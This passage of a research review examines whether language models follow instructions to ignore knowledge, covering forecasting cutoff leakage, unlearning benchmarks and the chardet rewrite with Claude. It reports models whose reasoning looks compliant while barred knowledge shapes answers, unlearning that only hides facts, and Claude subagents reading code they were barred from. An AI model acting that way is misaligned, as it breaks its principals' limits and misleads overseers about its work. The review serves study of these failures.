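The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of elections and wars more thoroughly because these events receive so much coverage, which makes the outcomes harder to suppress. This is plausible, but they did not measure coverage. Each percentage also depends on only a few dozen questions, because the 201 earlier questions were spread over six subjects.

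The models' written reasoning rarely showed leakage. Li and colleagues had the models reason before answering and used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff. It found none in more than 98% of cases, and human reviewers agreed with its judgements 94% of the time on a sample of 36. The gap remained even though the models had almost always complied by the usual standard of surface compliance.

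Leakage can be hard to detect by reading a model's reasoning. A Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires were rare and that 10–20% might be a rough starting point, then answered 4%. No ceasefire followed. Knowledge of the outcome may have lowered the number, but a careful forecaster could also have said 4%. The leakage was obvious when a smaller Gemini model was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It wrote that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the application, which they did two months or more after the cutoff, and answered 100%.

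### Are the later questions just harder?

Li and colleagues compare two different sets of questions, so the gap could arise because the later ones were harder. They checked this using Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. These had an average Brier score of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Models given the instruction still had an average gap of at least 0.064.

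The two sets of questions also differ in how far ahead the models had to forecast, and the human forecasts do not control for this. The models were instructed to stop at January 2023 for every question, but the earlier questions had answers within about 15 months of that date, while the later ones took at least two years. A model that obeyed perfectly would probably do worse on the later questions simply because it had to look further ahead. The people on Metaculus did not have this handicap, because they forecast soon after each question opened. Some of the remaining 52% may therefore be due to distance in time rather than leakage.

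Li and colleagues' other check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions. Questions about the last three months of 2024 cover a period after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

| Questions | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both training cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek was much more accurate on the questions whose answers it could have learned but slightly less accurate on the rest, so better forecasting alone doesn't explain its results. Each model's scores also got worse around its own training cutoff. This is good evidence that leakage persisted despite the instruction, although it comes from only two models and cannot confirm the 52% figure.

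The check depends on knowing when each model's training data ended. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek has not published one. Published cutoffs can also be misleading. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on economic data from after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. If any of Li and colleagues' models had similar gaps, they would not have known the answers to some of the earlier questions, and the experiment would have understated leakage on the rest.

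### Why reasoning models do better on one test and worse on another

Some developers train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. These reasoning models did much better than other models on the questions about consequences in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14–20% for GPT-4o. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the instruction left a larger gap for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). When all the models had to reason before answering, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

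The two tests probably reward different things. The Olympics question has a definite answer under the cutoff, and a model can reach it by using the knowledge it was told to forget. It can recall that the pandemic delayed the Games by a year, conclude that nobody in 2018 could have known this, and answer 2020. Reasoning helps with each of these steps. The answer matches the one the reference model would give, even though the model used its knowledge of the pandemic throughout.

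A model cannot correct a forecast in this way. If it knows that a candidate won, it would have to work out the probability it would have given without knowing, which it cannot recall from memory. It can also easily find sound arguments for the outcome it knows. Li and colleagues suggest that training makes this worse, because a model that remembers the outcome can build a plausible argument for it and be rewarded both for the correct answer and for reasoning that looks compliant.

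Neither study tested these explanations, and the evidence that reasoning models are worse is weak. Li and colleagues included only three reasoning models. They also counted gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version as non-reasoning models, although OpenAI trained both to reason before answering.

Asai and colleagues' results only partly fit the first half of the explanation. Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step made it worse on consequences, so writing out reasoning is not enough. The model also has to identify a fact it has just recalled as too recent, and training may make reasoning models better at this.

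### Recall of economic data

Forecasting economic statistics is a hard test of a prompted cutoff because models remember many of the actual figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to its training cutoff in October 2023. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points. For the daily closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, its average error was 0.6% before the cutoff and 17% after it.

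They then told the model that its knowledge ended in 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter until 2023. They varied whether this restriction appeared in the system prompt, the user's message or both. The last column shows how often the model was right about whether growth had exceeded 2.5%.

| Where the restriction appeared | Quarters after 2010 that the model answered | Correct among those answered |
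|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 of 51 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 of 50 | 67% |
| Both | 13 of 51 | 69% |

When the restriction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and just as accurate for later ones. No real forecaster comes close to that accuracy. When the restriction was in the user's message, the model refused to answer most of the questions, so it could evidently tell which quarters the instruction barred.

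GPT-4o probably would not have refused if it had truly lacked the knowledge. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it, with no restriction, about six quarters that came after its real training cutoff, it gave an estimate for all of them. The estimates it did give under the stricter versions were much less accurate, with an average error of about 0.6 percentage points compared with 0.05, but those averages cover only 13 and 18 quarters.

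In a second experiment, the model had to give the S&P 500's closing level for each day without using any information from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, only slightly more than the 0.61% without the restriction, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the instruction failed. The small error is weak evidence of this, because the model was allowed to use the previous day's level, and the index rarely moves far in a day. For days after its training cutoff, GPT-4o could not have memorized the answer, but its average error was still only 0.64% when the researchers supplied the two previous closing levels.

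The direction of each day's movement is better evidence. GPT-4o got the direction right 81% of the time without the restriction and 70% with it. On later days, when it had the previous levels but could not know the answer, it was right only 54% of the time. The instruction therefore had some effect, but a good deal of leakage remained.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a model's answers under such an instruction cannot, on their own, reveal what it would have said if it had never learned the outcome. Whatever answer it gives, a version without that knowledge could have given the same answer or any other. A correct forecast may come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one may be a real attempt or the work of a model that remembers the outcome and imitates a worse forecaster.

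The proof assumes that researchers have only the instructed answers. They can learn more by adding an assumption. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that earlier and later questions are equally hard. Other researchers measure the leakage in a particular forecasting system without trying to prevent it, as in *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025).

Crane and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 3.5. When they asked it to forecast the next quarter using only what people knew at the time, it was only modestly less accurate than when it could use everything, and often somewhat better than the median professional forecaster. This could have been leakage or skill. They therefore looked for a mistake that a model would be unlikely to make without knowledge of the future. They asked for growth in a given quarter, told the model to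 ignore all later data, and calculated two quantities:

error = actual growth − the model's estimate

surprise = actual growth in the next quarter − what professional forecasters had expected for it

If the model ignores later data, its error in one quarter should be unrelated to the surprise in the next. Crane and colleagues found that, in data from 1990 to 2024 excluding 2020, a positive surprise of one percentage point was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. Later growth apparently affected the model's memory of earlier growth. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the relationship appeared only after they adjusted for expected growth and for growth in the current and earlier quarters.

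### What the date in the prompt changes

Paleka and colleagues found that a date in the prompt can also make a model more forthcoming. GPT-4o normally gives its training cutoff as October 2023, and when asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it said there was no public record of one. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on November 15. (It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.)

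Qian and colleagues tested how a date affects a model's answers and its reports of its own knowledge. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, and asked models to choose between possible values. To make the test harder, they calculated accuracy only on interest-rate decisions and on facts for which repeating the previous month's value would be wrong. They scored the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not help. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

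GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, and GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It had still chosen the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. So a researcher who kept only the questions GPT-5 said it could not answer would keep many whose answers it had learned.

In another version, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value and to say whether it already knew the outcome. It answered yes for 39% of the facts. When they added a sentence telling it to assume that the date was the last day of the month before, that share fell to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

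## Does removing knowledge by training do what an instruction cannot?

A developer who can change a model's weights can try unlearning instead of relying on an instruction. Researchers judge the result against a reference model, as in the definition of full compliance. For a large commercial model, training a reference model would mean repeating the whole training run, so researchers set up cases small enough for them to train both models.

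### Two hundred authors who do not exist

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each one, covering their birthplace, parents, books and prizes. Two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, were then fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. No other text mentions these authors, so every fact has a single known source, like the ridge's spreading rate that appears only in the textbook. The task is to make a fine-tuned model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Making the reference model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the original model again, this time on only the remaining authors.

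To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues measure how strongly each one prefers a correct answer to wrong ones:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(correct answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. The correct answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually probable. For an author of historical fiction, a wrong answer might be that she writes romance. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the correct one scores 0.5, the truth ratio is 0.4. A model that never learned about the author will usually have a higher ratio.

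Two authors have 40 questions between them, so each model produces 40 truth ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. For every value r, it finds the share of each model's ratios that fall below r, and it takes the largest gap:

D = largest value of |F₁(r) − F₂(r)|

F₁ is the share for the edited model and F₂ the share for the reference model. Suppose the gap is largest at r = 0.6, with 28 of the edited model's 40 ratios below that value and 10 of the reference model's 40. D is then 18/40, or 0.45. If both models had the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons, so p = 0.0005. This p-value is called the forget quality, and a model fails if its forget quality is below 0.05.

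A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference. With the 40 questions about two authors, a gap of 12 questions (30 percentage points) still passes, at p = 0.054. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 10 percentage points is enough to fail. A method can therefore pass on two authors and fail on 20 even if it works equally well on both.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none passed their test for forgetting two authors, even after extra training. Some passed for larger groups but left the models useless. When asked about an author's plans, one edited model ended its answer with "running running running". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a much better result with a later method, a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, using a helper model trained towards the opposite goals. TOFU is still widely used, and *Grokked Models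 are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models.

### What each method changes

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the adjustment:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient on the barred text

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the barred text, but the formula has no built-in stopping point. The model uses the same weights to predict other text, so it gets worse at that too. Developers therefore usually mix in ordinary training on text the model should still predict well.

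Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as it succeeds. Let r be the passage's probability under the edited model divided by its probability under the original. Compared with gradient ascent, the push has a strength of:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the strength are both 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the strength falls to about 0.013 once the passage is e⁵⁰ times less probable. In a passage of 500 tokens, this only requires each token to become about 10% less probable.

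Other methods change different parts of the process:

- Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the barred subject with some version of "I don't know". It changes the reply and may leave the stored fact alone.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the activations. It trains the model so that barred text produces activations close to a random vector in a chosen layer, while other text produces much the same activations as before.
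- The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the barred text until it overfits. Developers note how much each weight changed and subtract that change from the original weights.
- Who's Harry Potter, named after the books that its developers wanted a model to forget, also uses an overtrained copy. In one version, the program subtracts the copy's influence from the probabilities of the next word and leaves the original weights unchanged.

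### Real news articles

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on the Harry Potter books and on BBC news articles that appeared after the base model's release. For the news test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of articles and tried to remove one of them. The reference model had trained only on the other. They measured four things:

- For verbatim memory, the model continues a barred article from its opening words, and a program scores the overlap with the real continuation.
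- For factual memory, it answers questions about the barred articles.
- For usefulness, it answers questions about the articles it should keep.
- For what they call privacy leakage, a membership test tries to tell the barred articles from similar ones that the model never saw, using the probabilities the model assigns to them.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Usefulness | Membership score |
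|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| NPO with retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |

Only the reference model forgets the right amount and remains fully useful. Gradient ascent alone scores zero on the barred articles because the model can no longer answer anything. Lee and colleagues count zero as a success, but full compliance would mean scoring like a model that never saw the articles, which still gets 20.8 and 33.1.

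The membership score is the percentage difference between how well the test separates the two groups of articles in the edited model and how well it does so in the reference model:

membership score = (AUC of edited model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

An AUC of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the groups, while 0 and 1 mean it separates them perfectly, in opposite directions. The original model has an AUC close to 0 because it assigns the barred articles unusually high probability. Who's Harry Potter has an AUC close to 1 because it assigns them unusually low probability. The barred articles therefore stand out about as clearly as before, but in the opposite direction.

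Usefulness fell further when Lee and colleagues removed more articles or made several removal requests in a row. A company that received a new request every month would face both problems.

### Plain instructions on the same tests

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) asked whether all this training was necessary. They told models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books, and had GPT-4 rate the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the series. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 with the instruction seemed less familiar with the books than any of the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones.

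On TOFU, a one-line instruction did not change the answers, but filters worked very well. The simplest filter blocked any text containing a barred author's name. For two authors, it blocked every answer it should have and no others. Thaker and colleagues concluded that prompts and filters could match fine-tuning on the existing tests, and that researchers needed measures that could tell these methods apart.

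A name filter removes nothing from the weights. It scored perfectly because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and because Thaker and colleagues counted a refusal as successful forgetting, although the reference model would usually guess. They acknowledge that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test, but argue that this matters less if users see only the model's answers and have no reference model to compare them with. GPT-4's low familiarity score has a similar weakness, since it came from refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter. The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 58% to 19%.

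*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the statistical test to a plain instruction. The table gives the forget quality for two authors in three small models.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Phi-1.5 | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Plain instruction | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Output filter | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.00007 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.007 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
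| GUARD | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.405 |

The instruction fails on all three models, and gradient ascent narrowly passes on one. For Llama-2-7B, the p-values correspond to a largest gap of 18 questions out of 40 with the instruction and 15 with gradient ascent, so training was only three questions better.

GUARD passes TOFU's statistical test every time, but it is also a filter, more elaborate than the name filter. It detects questions about a barred author, looks up the answer that the model should not give, and blocks that answer's key words while the model writes. Neither filter changes the model's weights, so passing the test does not show that a method has removed any knowledge.

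The instruction also affected the models differently. It cut Phi-1.5's overlap with the correct answers to 11%, far below the reference model's 43%, but OPT-2.7B's overlap stayed at about 76%.

On the news articles from *MUSE*, the instruction reduced verbatim memory to 15.4, somewhat below the reference model's score. It reduced factual memory to 47.9, about halfway from the original model's score to the reference model's. The membership score hardly changed, at −99.6. Deng and colleagues report exactly the same usefulness with and without the instruction, probably because they added it only to questions about the barred articles. Leaving the instruction in place for a whole conversation would likely make the model less useful.

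### Asking without the author's name

An instruction or a filter may work only because the question makes the barred subject obvious. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting the TOFU questions without names. For example, one question was about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a civil engineer. The rewritten version described Hsiao only as a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership. Another language model then judged whether each answer revealed the barred fact.

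| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 15.6% |
| Reference | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| Plain instruction | 58.5% | 22.4% |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' corrector | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The instruction lowered the rate on direct questions by about 40 percentage points but raised it on indirect ones. The cause is unclear, but naming the barred subject in the instruction may help the model work out whom the question is about. The instruction also reduced the model's score on the authors it was supposed to remember, from 0.995 to 0.865.

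The reference model gave the fact in almost a quarter of its answers to direct questions, although its training data did not include those authors. Many of the invented facts are easy to guess from the others. For instance, an author from Baku draws inspiration from the city's rich culture. A method that lowers this rate to 2% therefore does more than full compliance requires. Kim and colleagues do this deliberately, because they think people who ask for removal want the fact to stop appearing, however the model arrived at it.

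The corrector searches a list of barred facts for any that match the model's draft, then rewrites the draft if it reveals one. The teacher could supply such a list by copying out the textbook's contents, but the corrector would then also remove the year of the survey voyage, which the reference model could have learned from 39 other documents.

### Hidden or removed?

RMU's results are the clearest sign of hidden knowledge. Judging by direct questions, RMU seems to have removed almost all of the targeted knowledge, but on indirect questions the edited model revealed the facts nearly as often as the original. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights, and the training had mainly changed how the model responded when an author's name appeared. The edited model's answers to direct questions were also often incoherent, so a user could easily tell which authors the developers had targeted.

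NPO did about as well as the reference model on indirect questions, which may mean that it removed more knowledge. But its score on the authors it should have kept fell by half, so it may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer questions of this kind.

Maini et al. warned that a model can stop giving an answer while still assigning it about the same probability. Thaker et al. and Lee et al. both cite other studies in which knowledge reappeared after unlearning. These findings show that a low score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence that training has removed a fact, though they don't prove that training can never remove one. This matters to the teacher because a hidden fact can still influence an explanation that nobody thought to test.

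Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, point out that a reasoning model trained to refuse may still write a fact it was meant to forget in its reasoning before concluding that it does not know. Consistent refusals also reveal which subjects the developers tried to remove. One alternative extends RMU to the reasoning, but this can make that text unreadable and weaken the model's general ability to reason.

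Li and colleagues instead have the model invent a different answer to each barred question and write reasoning that leads to it. They then train the model to prefer these responses to its current ones, and repeat this as its output changes. They report that the method removes the knowledge from both reasoning and answers without harming the model's reasoning ability. However, it trains the model to give particular false answers, while a reference model would spread its guesses over many possibilities. The prompted-cutoff experiments also showed that a reasoning trace without the barred knowledge is limited evidence that the knowledge is gone.

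### Training without the barred text

A developer could avoid these problems by training and using the reference model itself. Economists have done this with cutoff dates. *DatedGPT* describes twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens and took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 200,000 hours on the same processors and would still be small by current standards. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, call the approach prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

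*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period with ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. An automatic judge compared their answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. The judge preferred the 1999 version's answers 12.6% of the time and the 2024 version's 16.8% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

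Most of that loss of ability comes from the small amount of training text, since even the version with the latest cutoff lost more than 80% of its comparisons. The *DatedGPT* results fit this explanation. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 on seven standard tests and the 2024 model 41.8, close to ordinary models of the same size. But all twelve models scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. The models are useful for measuring leakage but could hardly replace a leading model.

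### Which date counts?

A date filter's accuracy depends on the dates it uses. *DatedGPT* uses the date when a program collected each web page. This is cautious, because a page collected in 2013 cannot describe 2015, but it excludes some permitted text, such as an article from the 1990s that the program first collected in 2016.

ChronoGPT uses publication dates, which keep more old text but are riskier when a date is wrong. He and colleagues mention scanned print with the wrong date. A website that updates an article without changing its date could cause the same problem. Repeated text is less of a risk when removing everything after a cutoff than when removing a single book, because a filter that drops everything after 2013 also drops every later copy and summary.

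Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to follow instructions, because people or recent models wrote most of the available examples. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each example and kept only those it was completely confident contained nothing from after 1999, though they acknowledge that GPT-4.1 could make mistakes. *DatedGPT* used a recent model to turn documents from each year into questions and answers, then used a program to reject any pair with words that were not in the source document, apart from common connecting words. This blocks new facts, but recent models still chose which documents and details to ask about, so a little hindsight could remain.

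He and colleagues checked for leakage by having the models complete sentences about six major events, such as the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. The models got 76 of 80 completions right for events before their cutoffs and none of 76 for events after them. This test rules out gross errors in the filtering, but it would not detect a few misdated articles about a minor company.

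Researchers can also measure leakage directly by comparing models with different cutoffs. *DatedGPT* had models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. It compared models trained only on text from before each headline's year with the 2024 model, whose training text covered nearly the whole period. A typical difference in the earlier models' judgements went with a difference of 0.28 percentage points in the next day's return, compared with 0.33 points for the 2024 model. The 2024 model's advantage may come partly from being slightly better in general. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues concluded that hindsight had only a modest effect, because their latest model was not consistently the best at judging older news.

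Training without the source would require a complete new training run to leave out the teacher's textbook. A publisher who also wanted to remove facts copied from the book into lecture notes would have to find all the notes. The programmer's request would require a reliable licence label on every piece of code in the training data, including fragments that people had pasted into forums without a label.

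## What happened when Claude was told not to use licensed code?

Without such labels, a programmer who wants to keep licensed code out of a project has to rely on telling the model not to use it. Dan Blanchard did this in February 2026, when he had Claude rewrite chardet, the Python library that detects text encodings. He later published the session transcripts and a list of every time Claude opened the old code. Blanchard has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check his account against the transcripts.

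Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by porting a C++ program from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which lets anyone change the code but requires them to release the changed version under the same licence. Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012. In 2015, the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every copy of the language.

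The licence does not apply to a program that is not based on the old code, so Blanchard decided to start again. He told Claude not to use any source code under the LGPL or the related GPL, not to look at the existing chardet code, and to begin in an empty repository. The rewrite took five days. In early March he released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two days later, Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, returned to object that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

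### Clean-room reimplementation

In a clean-room reimplementation, one team studies a program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Willison recounts that Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the start-up software built into IBM's personal computer. Because the second team can't copy code it has never seen, the company can show that any similarity between the two programs has another cause.

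Blanchard calls his process an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the requirements and Claude wrote the code. His long experience with the old code would have been acceptable if he had only written the specification, but he also reviewed and revised every part of the result. He used Claude partly so that the new code would not come from his own memory of the old library, but Claude had also learned the old code in training, and some old files entered its context during the work.

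In *The Chardet Controversy*, a lawyer's analysis of the dispute, Meeker suggests that an AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who reimplements the program. This would be more convincing if the model had never trained on the original. In *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Tso (2026) raises this problem for a stricter arrangement, in which one session of a model writes the specification and another writes the code. The second session never has the old code in its context, but it uses the same weights as the first. Tso also mentions that researchers extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

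The term fits better when the original source code is secret. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer who used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications, reportedly from public specifications and from observing how the programs behave. Adobe does not publish the source code of programs like Photoshop, so Claude probably had little of it to learn from, whereas chardet's code had been public for twenty years.

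### What the session logs record

The ban on looking at the old code restricted access, which people can check in logs. Blanchard used Claude Code, a program that can give parts of a task to subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own instructions. The table shows the main events.

| Date | What happened | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A subagent tried twice to list the files in the old repository, and Blanchard refused permission both times | A subagent |
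| 25 February | Claude fetched a file that assigns each encoding to an era, such as the modern web | Blanchard |
| 25 February | Claude read two files to help prepare data for the new statistical models | Blanchard |
| 26 February | Claude read a short file from two old versions to see how to call them in a speed comparison | Blanchard asked for the comparison |
| 27 February | Subagents read the whole of `universaldetector.py`, which has 567 lines | The subagents |

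The first attempts stopped only after Blanchard refused permission and moved the empty repository away from the folder that held his copy of the old code. Two days later, the subagents found the old code on GitHub. The new version had to accept four old settings, and the subagents were trying to learn how those settings behaved, so the task gave them a reason to look at the code that the instruction had barred.

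Claude had already written the detection engine, which identifies encodings, and Blanchard had committed it to the repository two days earlier. What the subagents read on 27 February therefore cannot have shaped the engine's original design, but it could have shaped the compatibility code that Claude wrote next. Blanchard admits that he had wanted to avoid exactly this kind of exposure. He adds that 510 of the file's 567 lines are his own according to git blame, a tool that shows who last changed each line. But git blame credits a person who rewords a line even if someone else designed what it does, and Blanchard himself says that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla.

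The logs also contradicted Blanchard's first account. He had told Pilgrim in March that he started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree", but Willison soon noticed in the published plan that Claude had consulted the file of encoding eras. According to the full list, which came later, Claude never opened the files that contained the old library's core detection code.

### What Claude remembered

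Claude knew a good deal about those files without opening them. After the rewrite, Blanchard asked it to describe the old library in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running any commands. The result, *chardet architecture regurgitation*, explains the main design correctly. The old library ran many "probers" in parallel, each testing for one encoding or a group of them, and chose the one with the highest confidence. The description also explains how the library used tables to rule out invalid byte sequences and character frequencies to decide between the remaining encodings.

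Blanchard checked the description against version 5.2.0, the latest release when Claude was trained, and found that Claude had the hierarchy of probers wrong, left out at least three of them, and gave an incorrect formula for one of the confidence scores. It also invented names for states that are only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concluded that Claude understood the design thoroughly but did not reliably reproduce the source.

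A single description may understate what a model knows. In yannleretaille (2026), *2026-03-12 Opus 4.6*, a GitHub user asked the same model, without tools, to explain chardet and include shortened excerpts from its code. The reply included two of the probers missing from Blanchard's test. It also contained the constant `MINIMUM_THRESHOLD = 0.20`, which the subagents had looked up in the old source on 27 February. Readers cannot tell from the log whether Claude had already used this value from memory while writing the engine.

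Blanchard argues that code in the context is riskier than code in the training data, because the model can copy text in its context far more accurately. This argument is good for word-for-word copying but weaker for design, since someone who has forgotten the details of a program can still reuse its structure. The knowledge that Blanchard had barred Claude from using was in its weights throughout the rewrite.

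### What the similarity tests compare

To show that Claude had not copied the old code, Blanchard compared versions of chardet with two plagiarism detectors. The first, JPlag, turns each program into a sequence of tokens that represent its structure, ignoring layout and variable names. It then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs. If m tokens match, and the programs have a and b tokens in total:

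average similarity = 2m / (a + b)

maximum similarity = m / (the smaller of a and b)

JPlag found three matching runs, totaling 47 tokens, between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. One was a block of import statements, which load other modules. Another set up a command-line tool. The third was a list of language codes that happened to have the same pattern as some unrelated settings.

The second detector, Copydetect, compares individual files. It converts short, overlapping stretches of each file into numbers, keeps some of these numbers as the file's fingerprint, and measures how much of the fingerprint appears in the other version.

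| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

The average similarity of 0.04% is the most striking figure but the least useful, because it would be low even if a large part of 7.0.0 came from 6.0.0. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, while 7.0.0 has about 4,000. JPlag's average between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was also low, at 3.30%, although Blanchard had kept the detection code unchanged. The maximum for that pair was 80%, so the rewrite's maximum of 1.30% is much better evidence for his case than the average.

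Copydetect's maximum of 59% is little cause for concern because it comes from a three-line file that starts the program, and almost every Python package has one like it. The next highest figure was 25%, for a file with common Python patterns and the names of encodings.

Blanchard didn't publish a comparison between 7.0.0 and 5.2.0, the latest version that Claude could have learned in training. The result would probably be similar, because 6.0.0 kept the detection code from 5.2.0. He also reports that git blame, even when set to search for copied lines, doesn't attribute any line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. This adds little evidence, since git blame would attribute a reworded line to whoever reworded it.

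Taken together, the tests are strong evidence that Claude did not reproduce long passages of the old code, from its context or from memory.

### Influence that leaves little similarity

A program can be derived from another without sharing any text with it. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The two texts would have little in common, but most people would agree that the new one came from the old.

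In a smaller example from Blanchard's logs, he told Claude to assign each encoding to the same era as version 6.0.0 did, so the old code certainly influenced that part of the new code. None of JPlag's three matches involves that part.

Copydetect found another overlap, a table of equivalent encodings that pairs "euc-kr" with "CP949", for instance. Blanchard argues that a programmer working from the Unicode specification would arrive at this table independently. But it appears to be the same table of encoding names that the subagents had taken from `universaldetector.py`, in which case Claude had recently read it. The table may well consist of facts that anyone can use, which might make copying it lawful but does not show that Claude produced it without the old code.

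The engines' designs differ much more. The old probers each kept a running score as they read the text. The new engine passes the text through twelve stages in turn, and each stage either settles the answer or removes some candidates. This is good evidence that Claude did not copy the old architecture. But a model that avoids a design it remembers is still using what it remembers, as in the stories that conspicuously avoided a secret word. If Claude had never learned chardet, it might have written a program more like the old one.

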